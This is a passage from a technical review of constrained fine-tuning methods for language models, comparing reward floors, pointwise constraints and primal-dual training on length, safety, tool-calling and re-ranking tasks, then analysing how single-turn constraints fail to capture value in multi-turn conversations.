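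Sullivan and Koller conclude that limiting drift to keep a model's reasoning readable will harm its performance. The theorem supports this only weakly, because its definition of drift includes the answers. A model that reasons in perfect English and is right 99 per cent of the time counts as having drifted from people who are right 60 per cent of the time. If the cap covered only the reasoning, a policy could copy human reasoning exactly and still always give the best answer, so the cap would not lower performance. But Sullivan and Koller argue that a correct answer after mistaken reasoning would mean that the words in the reasoning had changed meaning. A real network may also need its written reasoning to work out the answer. Sullivan and Koller cite better evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. Penalising the mixing made its reasoning more readable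 but lowered its performance.

The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Xu and colleagues cap the divergence from the trained model to a reference. As explained earlier, a finite cap of this kind can still allow the policy with the highest reward.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that reward training by itself puts no upper limit on drift, whereas supervised training does. To measure drift in practice, they trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics and tested how well other models could guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. The Llama and Gemma models, which could solve very few of the problems beforehand, wrote reasoning that was harder to follow after reward training than after supervised training. The Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. These results come from small models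 and a single dataset, but they suggest that a cap on drift matters most when the task is new to the model.

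## What has been shown on single-turn tasks

L3M is the most direct test of a supervised loss with reward floors. Dhillon and colleagues used it to teach LLaMA-7B, an early open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to follow instructions. One experiment set floors on response length, and the other set them on learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models met their floors in both experiments, with little increase in the supervised loss.

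The training data came from UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations. From each conversation, Dhillon and colleagues picked one answer at random as the demonstration and used everything before it as the input. They dropped pairs longer than 512 tokens, which left 340,000 for training and about 1,700 for testing. A typical response has about 120 tokens, so an input has room for only a few earlier exchanges. Those exchanges always come from the dataset, not from the model being trained.

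Dhillon and colleagues' main measure is what they call perplexity, by which they mean the average loss per token rather than, as is usual, its exponential. It is the supervised loss with each term divided by the length of the response. A loss of 0.805 on this scale means that the model gives the tokens of a demonstration a typical probability of about 45 per cent.

### Response length

In the length experiment, each model had a lower and an upper limit on its average response length. The table shows the results on test inputs.

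| Required average length (tokens) | Average length | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 121.6 | 0.805 |
| 50–100 | 81.3 | 0.804 |
| 100–150 | 120.7 | 0.804 |
| 50–75 | 64.4 | 0.807 |
| 75–100 | 88.2 | 0.808 |
| 100–125 | 111.7 | 0.810 |
| 125–150 | 126.5 | 0.809 |
| 75–87.5 | 82.9 | 0.811 |
| 87.5–100 | 92.7 | 0.809 |
| 100–112.5 | 104.8 | 0.810 |
| 112.5–125 | 117.3 | 0.810 |

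Every average falls inside its range, even when the range is only 12.5 tokens wide. The largest increase in the loss is 0.006, which lowers the typical probability of a token in a demonstration from 44.7 to 44.4 per cent.

The length requirement may not have caused even these small increases in loss. The supervised model's average of 121.6 tokens already lies between 112.5 and 125, so requiring that range should not have raised the loss, yet it rose by 0.005. The rise must come from the training method or from chance. For example, noise in the estimated average length may keep triggering the barrier at the edges of a narrow range. Chance also explains why two constrained models have a slightly lower loss than the supervised one, since adding a constraint cannot improve the best achievable loss.

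A rough calculation shows why a model can change the length of its responses with little increase in the supervised loss. Suppose that every sentence has 20 tokens and that the model stops after each sentence with probability 1/6. Its responses then average six sentences, or 120 tokens. Raising the stopping probability to 1/4 cuts the average to 80 tokens. If the demonstrations stop with probability 1/6, this change raises the loss averaged over all their tokens by only 0.001, because it affects only one prediction in every 20 tokens.

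The supervised loss depends on the probability of the demonstrations, which keep their original length, so it does not measure whether the shorter answers are good. Dhillon and colleagues give two examples of generated text, both correct. Asked for the four main types of macromolecules in living organisms, a model trained for short responses lists their names, and one trained for long responses adds what each type does. The paper reports no ratings by people or another model, so the evidence for control of the average length is much better than the evidence about quality. The experiment also has no comparison with primal-dual training or a tuned fixed weight.

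### Helpfulness and harmlessness

For the other experiment, Dhillon and colleagues trained two reward models, one on pairs of responses compared for helpfulness and one on pairs compared for harmlessness. The two scores are negatively correlated, so a model that gains on one tends to lose on the other. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B had low scores on both and a supervised loss of 1.316. Supervised training alone lowered the loss to 0.805 and gave a high helpfulness score, because the demonstrations teach the model to answer what the user asks.

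Dhillon and colleagues then tried several pairs of floors with L3M and with primal-dual training. Both methods minimised the same supervised loss, so the experiment compares how they set the multipliers. Both satisfied the floors. The L3M models had losses between 0.804 and 0.820, while every primal-dual model had a loss of 0.822 or more.

The primal-dual models also overshot their floors. Dhillon and colleagues' slides for ICLR 2025 describe the purpose of the constraints as "maximize rewards till requirements are met", but primal-dual training evidently kept raising the rewards after that point. By complementary slackness, a constraint with room to spare should have a multiplier of zero. Overshooting therefore suggests that the multipliers rose early in training and had not yet fallen far enough, which is a fault of tuning as much as of the method. The result supports the claim that L3M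 works without a search for the best learning rate, but it is weaker evidence that L3M would beat a well-tuned primal-dual run.

The reported spread of the losses, about 0.3, is the standard deviation across test examples. It reflects how much harder some demonstrations are to predict than others, and does not measure how much the average loss would vary across repeated training runs. Dhillon and colleagues point out that all the length-constrained models are within 0.02 standard deviations of the supervised model. A primal-dual model with a loss of 0.822 is within 0.06 standard deviations, so by the same measure it would also count as practically no worse than the supervised model.

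The standard error of the average is more useful, and with 1,700 test examples it is about 0.007 for each model. The uncertainty in the difference between two models is probably smaller, because both are tested on the same examples, but Dhillon and colleagues do not report it. They also do not report repeated runs, and the length experiment showed that the loss can rise by 0.005 when the constraint should have no effect. L3M had lower losses across several pairs of floors, so a real advantage is plausible, but its size is not established. The worst L3M model and the best primal-dual model may differ by as little as 0.002.

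### Pointwise constraints on three tasks

L3M's floors apply only to averages. Hounie and colleagues compared pointwise constraints with an average constraint and a fixed penalty on three tasks:

- **Safety:** A 7-billion-parameter Llama model, already fine-tuned on 1,000 long answers to ordinary instructions, learned to refuse about 12,000 harmful requests while staying close to the starting model on ordinary ones, under the limits on the probability of a set refusal described earlier.
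- **Tool calling:** Two models of about 1 billion parameters learned to choose between answering directly, calling an external tool, asking a follow-up question and stating that the request was impossible. The objective was to stay close to a reference model that could already call tools. The correct choice had to be likely and the wrong ones unlikely.
- **Re-ranking:** ModernBERT, a model that scores text instead of writing it, learned to put short passages near the top of a list of search results. For each query, the relevant passage had to outscore each of nine irrelevant passages by a set margin.

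The study is good evidence on the choice between average and pointwise constraints. But all these constraints apply to answers from the dataset, not to responses the model generated, so the study does not test a pointwise reward floor.

The table gives the average constraint violation among the worst 5 per cent of test examples, and the average objective. Lower is better for both, and the units differ between tasks.

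| Task and measure | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, worst 5% of violations | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Safety, objective | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Tool calling, worst 5% of violations | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Tool calling, objective | 8.16 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Re-ranking, worst 5% of violations | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Re-ranking, objective | 33 | 42 | 8.2 |

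The safety figures look small because the constraint applies to the average log-probability per token. For a harmful request, a violation of 0.31 means that the tokens of the refusal have, on average, about 73 per cent of the required probability. A ten-token refusal as a whole then has less than 5 per cent of the required probability. With a violation of 0.09, the same refusal has about 41 per cent.

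In Hounie and colleagues' tool-calling results, the objective was about the same under the average constraint (7, with a spread of 1) and the pointwise constraints (7.5, with a spread of 0.5). These figures do not support their statement that pointwise constraints gave a better average objective in all three settings. The advantage of pointwise constraints in tool calling was that violations were smaller.

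### How an average hides large violations

The re-ranking task shows the problem most clearly. As the required average margin rose from 50 to 100, the average amount by which test queries exceeded it grew from 59 to 155 points, but the shortfall among the worst 5 per cent also grew, from 112 to 145. The scores have no upper limit, so large margins on easy queries can offset failures on hard ones. A reward with a fixed range, such as 0 or 1, limits how much they can do so.

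The failures affected the rankings. Hounie and colleagues trained each method with several settings. For three of the resulting models, the top three passages had a similar average length, 62 to 64 tokens. The model trained with pointwise constraints ranked the relevant passage in the top three for 88 per cent of queries, compared with 81 per cent for the model trained with an average constraint and 78 per cent for the one trained with a fixed penalty.

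The full results contain one exception to the earlier finding that a larger fixed penalty hardly changes the worst violations. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut the shortfall among the worst 5 per cent from 112 to 21. But the model then made little progress on its objective of shorter passages. Its top three passages averaged 72 tokens, compared with 74 for a model trained for relevance alone. A single weight large enough for the hard queries left little pressure towards shorter passages on any query.

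### Refusing harmful requests

For the safety task, Hounie and colleagues also tested the models' generated responses. They counted a response to a harmful request as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They used GPT-5.1 to compare each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's, and corrected the win rates for length, so 50 per cent means no change. A separate classifier labelled responses to a second set of requests as harmless or harmful. As an outside comparison, they used Safe-DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that also uses safety labels.

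| Method | Refusals (%) | Win rate (%) | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 | 50.0 | 29.9 |
| Average constraint, loosest | 39.7 | 49.6 | 56.8 |
| Average constraint, middle | 70.0 | 44.2 | 88.0 |
| Average constraint, strictest | 100.0 | 41.2 | 96.4 |
| Pointwise constraints | 99.8 | 45.0 | 96.6 |
| Relaxed pointwise constraints, $\beta = 20$ | 73.0 | 46.8 | 76.6 |
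| Safe-DPO, setting with most refusals | 74.7 | 15.7 | 78.6 |

Models that refused practically every harmful request lost 5 percentage points of win rate when trained with pointwise constraints and about 9 with an average constraint. Hounie and colleagues attribute the larger loss to "average constraints or baseline methods", but Safe-DPO never reached full refusal, so only the two kinds of constraint can be compared at that level. The two scored practically the same on the harmlessness classifier, so the benefit of pointwise constraints was in helpfulness.

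The explanation for this benefit is uncertain. Hounie and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to a much larger KL divergence from the starting model. In their main results, the divergence is 5 under the strictest average constraint and 0.2 under pointwise constraints, but their appendix lists 0.17 and 0.15 for what appear to be the same settings. The share of harmless responses under the strictest average constraint also differs, from 78 per cent with a spread of 30 in the main results to 96.4 per cent in the appendix. This could be because training with this constraint varied widely between runs and the appendix reports a single good run. The paper reports no spread for the win rates, so the gap of about 4 points between the two methods is suggestive at best.

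Whether safety is measured by refusals or by the content of responses can also affect which model a developer would prefer. The relaxed version, which loosens the limit on difficult examples, refused about as often as the middle average constraint and had a higher win rate, 46.8 against 44.2 per cent. But the classifier judged only 76.6 per cent of its responses harmless, against 88.0 per cent for the average constraint.

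### Choosing when to use a tool

In the tool-calling test, the model's choice was whichever of four prepared answers it gave the highest probability. Hounie and colleagues scored each kind of choice with F1, which is high only if the model makes that choice when it should and rarely when it shouldn't. The scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model and method | Call a tool | Ask a follow-up question | State that it cannot answer |
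|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 57.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, average constraint | 77.1 | 60.2 | 87.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pointwise constraints | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| xLAM-2-1b, untrained | 57.2 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| xLAM-2-1b, average constraint | 84.1 | 75.8 | 86.2 |
| xLAM-2-1b, pointwise constraints | 83.6 | 80.9 | 86.1 |

The average constraint did worst on follow-up questions, where the user has left out something the tool needs. With Llama, it partly made up for this by doing better on impossible requests, and its score on follow-up questions varied by 12 points between runs. Pointwise constraints gave more even results. With xLAM, they gained 5 points on follow-up questions and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

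The same test offers some evidence on fixed weights. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) combines a loss that compares preferred and rejected answers with a fixed-weight supervised loss on the preferred answer. Hounie and colleagues tuned every method on Llama and reused the settings for xLAM. On Llama, CPO had the best average F1, 80.1 against 78.5 for pointwise constraints. On xLAM, CPO scored 78.7 with a spread of 6.8, while pointwise constraints scored 83.5 with a spread of 0.2. This is consistent with a threshold carrying over to a new model better than a weight does. However, another method with fixed penalties remained stable on both models, so the problem may be specific to CPO.

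### Tuning and new data

Hounie and colleagues also ran the controlled test of tuning that L3M's comparison lacked, although for pointwise constraints. On the re-ranking task, they varied the step size of the multipliers and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the relevant passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the score was highest at a step size of 1, where it reached 0.711, and fell to 0.488 at a step size of 0.001. With the augmented Lagrangian, the score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The separate multipliers added no noticeable training time, because the model already computes each example's violation as part of the loss.

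A constraint on every training example does not guarantee anything about new examples. Hounie and colleagues first ran the safety task on a different dataset, where pointwise constraints changed the losses on training examples but left those on test examples almost the same as with other methods. They then built a new dataset, keeping only examples whose harmfulness every annotator agreed on. The published safety results come from this second dataset and are therefore a favourable case. In another trial, a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers ordered 5 per cent more of the training pairs correctly with pointwise constraints than with a standard preference method, but did no better on the test pairs.

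### Constraints without a supervised loss

Constraints also work reasonably well without demonstrations when a program can check the answer. In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The reward was 1 if the query returned the right result. Further 0-or-1 scores checked, among other things, that the query ran and that the response had the right format, each with a floor of 95 per cent. On the two test sets of the Spider benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 85.2 and 86.7 per cent of questions correctly, slightly more than the 84.5 and 86.1 per cent published for SQL-R1, a model trained on a hand-designed sum of rewards. On the harder BIRD benchmark it scored 61.9 per cent, below SQL-R1's published 63.1 per cent but above the 60.9 per cent that Chen and colleagues obtained when they reproduced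 SQL-R1. They did not test their own rewards with fixed weights, so the constraints may not have caused the gains. OmniSQL, which had supervised training on up to 2.5 million examples compared with their 5,000, did better on all three test sets.

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* reports similarly mixed results for shorter reasoning. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average response on two mathematics benchmarks by 27 per cent, from 3,428 to 2,499 tokens, while accuracy rose slightly from 84.8 to 85.4 per cent. These results include a second training stage that raises accuracy without letting the responses grow again. With the first stage alone, accuracy was 84.5 per cent at 2,550 tokens, against 82.3 per cent at 2,461 tokens for a primal-dual version. With the larger Qwen3-4B, responses became 45 per cent shorter but accuracy fell from 65.8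 to 63.0 per cent. Accuracy can drop below the required floor on a benchmark even when it stays above it on the training batches.

### Why these tasks suit a constraint

In all of these tasks, a program can compute the constrained quantity from one input and one response, by counting the tokens, running the query, comparing an answer with the key or reading off the probability of a refusal. Nothing that happens later can change the result, so as soon as the model has produced a batch of responses, the trainer can score them and compare the average with the floor.

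Most of the floors also have a plain meaning. A developer can decide that answers should average 50 to 100 tokens, that 95 per cent of database queries should run, or that a model with shorter reasoning should be about as accurate as before, all without understanding the training method. She can then check each requirement on new inputs by counting. The exceptions are the learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which are log-probabilities from a reward model and have no natural threshold.

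## What a single-turn constraint leaves out of a conversation

The value of a reply can depend on what happens later in the conversation. A question from the model gives the user nothing immediately, but the user's answer may make the next reply much better. The reward floors of Dhillon and colleagues apply to each response alone, so they do not account for this benefit. The inputs also come from a dataset, whereas a deployed model continues conversations that it helped to write. The supervised loss has the same limitation because it trains the model to continue other speakers' conversations, so the model never has to recover from its own early errors during training.

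### A conversation as a decision problem

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The state at turn $t$ is the history $s_t = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_t)$, everything up to the user's latest message. The action is the model's response $y_t$. The transition adds this response and the user's reply $x_{t+1}$ to the history, giving $s_{t+1}$. The model can influence the user's reply but not determine it. The conversation ends after $T$ responses.

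The cumulative reward of a policy is

$$J_{\text{cum}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, y_t)\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ all turns count equally. In many dialogue tasks every term except the last is zero because, as Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, point out, success or failure often shows only when the conversation is over.

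The value of a response is its own reward plus what is expected to follow:

$$Q^\pi(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{t+1}}\big[V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,y)\big],$$

with $V^\pi = 0$ once the conversation has ended. The superscript matters, because the value depends on the policy that writes the remaining replies. The policy gradient keeps its earlier form, except that $Q^\pi(s_t, y_t)$ replaces $r(x,y)$ as the weight on each response. Single-turn training uses only the first term of $Q^\pi$.

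Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, add that the model usually can't observe the user's type. Two users with different needs may send the same opening message. The model can only hold a belief, meaning a probability for each type of user, and update it each time the user replies. A question can therefore be valuable for what the answer reveals about the user.

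### The clarifying question

Suppose a user sends an ambiguous request in a two-turn conversation. The model can guess what the user means and answer immediately, or it can ask.

| First response | First-turn reward | Second-turn reward | Cumulative reward ($\gamma = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the model asks with probability $q$, its average first-turn reward is $0.5 - 0.3q$ and its average cumulative reward is $0.9 + 0.3q$. A floor of 0.4 on the first-turn reward allows the model to ask at most one third of the time. A floor of 1.1 on the cumulative reward requires it to ask at least two thirds of the time. No policy meets both floors, although either can be met alone.

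The first-turn floor overrides even good demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators ask 80 per cent of the time. Imitation alone gives a cumulative reward of 1.14, but a first-turn reward of only 0.26. Training with the first-turn floor lowers $q$ to one third, which raises the supervised loss on this choice from 0.50 to 0.96 and cuts the cumulative reward to 1.00. Nothing in the training logs would look wrong, since the multiplier settles at 7 and the model meets its floor.

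Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, call choosing a reply by its immediate reward "myopic". They give examples of replies that had similar immediate rewards but led to conversations that differed in harmfulness.

### Whose histories the model learns from

A developer might include second turns among the inputs and set a floor on the average over both turns. The result then depends on where the second-turn histories come from. Suppose they come from a dataset in which half of the first responses were questions. The average second-turn reward is then 0.7 whatever the trained model does on the first turn, and the measured average is

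$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.3q) + 0.7\big] = 0.6 - 0.15q.$$

A floor of 0.55 on this average allows the model to ask at most one third of the time. If the histories come from the model's own conversations, the average is $0.45 + 0.15q$, and the same floor requires the model to ask at least two thirds of the time. Using the dataset histories reverses the effect of the constraint, because the benefit of asking appears only in histories that the model's own questions produced.

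Gao and colleagues tested both the source of the histories and the use of later rewards. They trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with closely related updates, using a 70-billion-parameter one to simulate the user. Some versions learned only from the last response of a conversation, while others learned from a response at any turn, which the trainer scored after the model and the simulator had finished the conversation. The table gives the percentage of test conversations in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original one.

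| Response trained | Histories | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Dataset | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last only | Model's own | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn | Dataset | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn | Model's own | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each change improved the average, and the version with both did best. Compared with the version with neither, it was about 5 points worse on the first turn and 10 points better on the fifth. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences between the averages are only suggestive, but the gain on the fifth turn is too large to be due to chance.

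A model's own conversation histories are only as realistic as the simulated user in them. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared training a 4-billion-parameter model on fixed histories with training it on conversations with simulators. On mathematics tutoring, accuracy was 85.0 per cent with fixed histories and 89.3 per cent with an off-the-shelf simulator. On document editing, the score for overlap with the target text fell from 33.8 with fixed histories to 26.1 with the off-the-shelf simulator. Wang and colleagues blame the drop on simulators that accept bad work too readily. Using a simulator fine-tuned on example conversations raised tutoring accuracy to 91.5 per cent and the editing score to 34.6. They describe this fine-tuning as alignment with human behaviour, but the example conversations came from a larger language model playing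 the user.

### Early errors and the supervised loss

Wang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics tutor trained only on expert conversations. If the tutor makes a small mistake on the first turn, the student is confused or objects. The training conversations never show how an expert recovers from this, so the tutor becomes more likely to make further errors.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result on compounding errors. A model that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert meets can make up to about $T^2\epsilon$ errors when it acts on its own for $T$ steps. The paper cites a prediction task in which a slip makes every later output wrong until another slip cancels it. With a 1 per cent chance of a slip at each step, its formula gives 0.52 expected errors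 over 10 steps and 1.86 over 20, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if slips did not affect later outputs.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the trained model, has the expert label the situations the model reached, and adds those labels to the training data. For a language model, people would have to write good replies to conversations the model had already spoiled. The benefit depends on how easily an expert could still rescue the conversation. If one bad reply does only limited damage, training on the situations the model reaches keeps the total loss roughly proportional to $T$.

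Wang and colleagues extend the quadratic bound to dialogue. For a policy $\pi$ and the policy $\pi'$ that produced the data,

$$|J_{\text{cum}}(\pi) - J_{\text{cum}}(\pi')| \;\leq\; R_{\max}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn and $\varepsilon_t$ is the average difference between the two policies' response probabilities at turn $t$, measured on the data's histories. A difference on the first of five turns counts five times and one on the last turn counts once. If every $\varepsilon_t$ is equal, the sum is 15 times that value for five turns and 55 times for ten. However, this limits how far two policies can differ in either direction, including for the better. Wang and colleagues present the theorem as proof that training on fixed histories fails, but it shows only that such training comes with a weak guarantee.

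*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that quadratic growth can be avoided. The bound of Ross and colleagues is based on the number of wrong choices, whereas language models train on log-probabilities. The paper proves that, with this loss, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, assuming that the total reward has a fixed range, the candidate policies are not too complex, and one of them matches the expert.

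The reason is visible in the KL divergence between whole conversations. If users react to a given history in the same way whoever wrote it, their replies cancel, and

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\mathcal{D}}\,\|\,P_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $P_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $P_\theta$ are the distributions of whole conversations with the demonstrators and with the model. The right-hand side is the excess supervised loss, added up over the turns. A model with almost no excess loss therefore produces nearly the same conversations as the demonstrators, and seldom reaches a history they would not have reached. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the two average rewards differ by at most $R$ times the square root of half this sum (Pinsker's inequality). An excess of 0.01 per response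 over ten responses limits the difference to 22 per cent of $R$.

A reward floor weakens this reassurance, because an active floor moves the model away from the demonstrations. In the length experiment of Dhillon and colleagues, the supervised loss rose by at most 0.006 per token, or about 0.7 for a response of 120 tokens. Over ten such responses the bound exceeds $R$, so it no longer guarantees that the conversations are good, though they may be. A model that cannot represent the demonstrators' behaviour has a similar problem. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), errors grow again under next-token training in some simple cases of this kind, and efficient algorithms can reduce the growth only to a limited extent.

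Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer. They took conversations in which users revealed a task piece by piece, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set, a placeholder repeated to the original length had almost the same effect as a short one (0.068 and 0.069), so the shorter history was not the cause.

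Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 64 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvements may be due to chance, since each conversation had about six attempts. Replacing a reply can also remove useful content along with harmful content, and the small average effect combines the two. Because the user's messages stayed fixed, the average also excludes any harm a reply did by changing what the user said next. The study suggests that some of a model's earlier replies affect its final answer, but many do not.

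### Can a single-turn constraint be enough?

There are good reasons to keep the single-turn formulation. It is simpler, it works with existing training methods, and a developer can change the inputs or the reward without changing the form of the constraint.

The easiest change is to give the reward model the whole history as input, so that it can give a lower score to a reply that repeats or contradicts an earlier one. However, this doesn't add credit for later benefits. The clarifying question still scores 0.2 on the first turn if the reward model measures only how much the reply helps now. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the reward model scored the whole conversation in every version, and training on responses from any turn still worked better than training on last responses alone.

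Another option is to draw the inputs from the model's own conversations. If all conversations have $T$ turns and there is no discounting, the cumulative reward is $T$ times the average reward per turn. Ross and colleagues use the same identity for costs. For two-turn conversations, requiring an average reward of at least 0.55 per turn is the same as requiring a cumulative reward of at least 1.1.

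The constraint is now correct, but a single-turn trainer would enforce it wrongly. Suppose the demonstrators ask half of the time. The imitating model then averages 0.525 per turn, which is below the floor, so the multiplier rises. The single-turn policy gradient treats each history as given and weights each response by its own reward. On the first turn, that reward is 0.2 for asking and 0.5 for answering, so the model asks less often. The average falls towards 0.45, the multiplier rises further, and the model asks even less. The logs would look as if the floor were unreachable, although the model could meet it by asking two thirds of the time. To correct this, the trainer must weight the first response by its value, which is 1.2 for asking and 0.9 for answering.

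The identity also fails when the model can affect how long a conversation lasts. A single reply worth 0.7 that ends the conversation has a higher reward per turn than the clarifying question (0.7 versus 0.6) but a lower cumulative reward (0.7 versus 1.2).

The most promising option is a reward that already estimates the future. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by the expected quality of the whole conversation that contains it:

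$$\text{MR}(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation}) \,\big|\, s_t, y_t\big].$$

This "multiturn-aware reward" is estimated by continuing the conversation for a few turns with a language model as the user. $R^*$ combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. If $R^*$ were the cumulative reward in the two-turn example, asking would score 1.2 and answering 0.9. Requiring the first response to score at least 1.1 on average would then make the model ask at least two thirds of the time, and ordinary one-step training would push it towards asking. The single-turn formulation succeeds here, although the reward now has to account for later turns.

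Wu and colleagues found in tests on document editing that looking one to three turns ahead gave better results than using immediate rewards, and they judged two turns a good compromise between results and cost. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of a separate set of ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent before training and 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it also asked on 28 per cent of unambiguous questions, up from about 10 per cent.

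These estimates become outdated as the model changes, because they depend on how it will continue the conversation. Suppose an untrained model makes poor use of the user's answer and earns 0.5 on the second turn instead of 1.0. Asking is then worth 0.7, less than answering at once. If the trainer keeps that score, it will discourage questions even after the model has learned to use the answers. An overestimate is more dangerous for a constraint. Suppose the trainer stores the score of 1.2, and a separate limit on length later makes the second reply worse, so that it earns 0.6. A model that always asks would appear to exceed the floor of 1.1 when its actual reward is 0.8.

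Simulating again as the model changes keeps the estimates from going stale. Gao and colleagues do this at each of their two iterations, and Wu and colleagues do it in the online version of their method. The online version did slightly better than the version trained on stored conversations, for example 16.5 against 15.5 per cent on mathematics problems. But it started from the model trained on stored conversations and was trained for longer, so fresh estimates may not explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues reproduced the stored-conversation version with a different model, that model's accuracy on mathematics was 82.3 per cent, the same as before training. Possible causes include stale estimates and the fixed histories.

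### What coherence would have to mean

Wu and colleagues also argue that a model can earn a high reward on every turn without producing a good result. In their example, a user wants an engaging article, and the model drafts a good introduction and later a good conclusion, but the two do not fit together. The article lacks coherence, which a reward can measure only if the developer defines it as a property of the whole conversation.

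A workable definition is a score $C(s)$ that a judge can compute from any history. The score might depend on whether replies contradict earlier ones, whether they respect what the user has already asked for, whether the model requests information it already has, and whether the parts of the work fit together. A judge with the full history can detect a contradiction or a repeated question immediately, but may not be able to tell whether the parts fit until the last one is written.

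To turn such a score into rewards for single replies, the trainer can reward the change in it:

$$r_t = C(s_{t+1}) - C(s_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = C(s_{T+1}) - C(s_1).$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the improvement over the whole conversation. If the trainer rewarded the score itself at every turn, a good start would count again on each later turn, and the model could increase its total reward by prolonging the conversation.

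Wan and colleagues apply the same idea to knowledge of the user. They reward the model when an exchange improves its guess about the user's type, and rely on a theorem that adding $\gamma\phi_{t+1} - \phi_t$ to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, where $\phi_t$ measures the quality of the guess at turn $t$. In a conversation of fixed length, the last turn has to cancel any remaining credit. In the two-turn example, a credit of 0.6 for asking changes its first-turn reward from 0.2 to 0.8 and its second-turn reward from 1.0 to 0.4. The expected second-turn reward is now 0.4 after either first response, and a first-turn floor of 0.7 requires the model to ask at least two thirds of the time, as the cumulative floor of 1.1 did. But 0.6 is exactly the original difference in expected second-turn reward between the two responses, so choosing the right credit again requires an up-to-date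 estimate of future reward.

Coherence also cannot be the only aim, because a model that always replied "I see" would never contradict itself. It is better to minimise the supervised loss while requiring a minimum level of coherence. The developer then has to decide whether that minimum applies to each reply or to each whole conversation. If 95 per cent of replies are consistent with what came before and failures are independent, about 60 per cent of ten-reply conversations are free of contradictions.

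## Whether single-turn training carries over to conversations

Single-turn training only partly carries over to conversations. In most of the experiments below, models trained on single replies did better in conversation than before that training, but not as well as models trained on conversations. None of the experiments combines a supervised loss with a reward floor, so they are only indirect evidence about methods such as L3M.

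Training on conversations can change the data, the objective, or both. A developer can train the model on replies from later in a conversation and still score each reply separately, or can change the objective so that a reply also gets credit for what happens after it. If the developer uses a reward floor, the first change only adds conversations to the training inputs and leaves the constraint as it is, but the second requires a different constraint.

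### Repeating a failed answer

A user who gets a wrong answer may say only "try again". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, compared how published models respond over several turns before and after single-turn reward training. They call an answer effective if the model has not already given it in the same conversation. The share of effective answers fell in every case they report, under four reinforcement learning algorithms:

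| Algorithm | Model size (parameters) | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0 | 65.7 |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0 | 15.4 |
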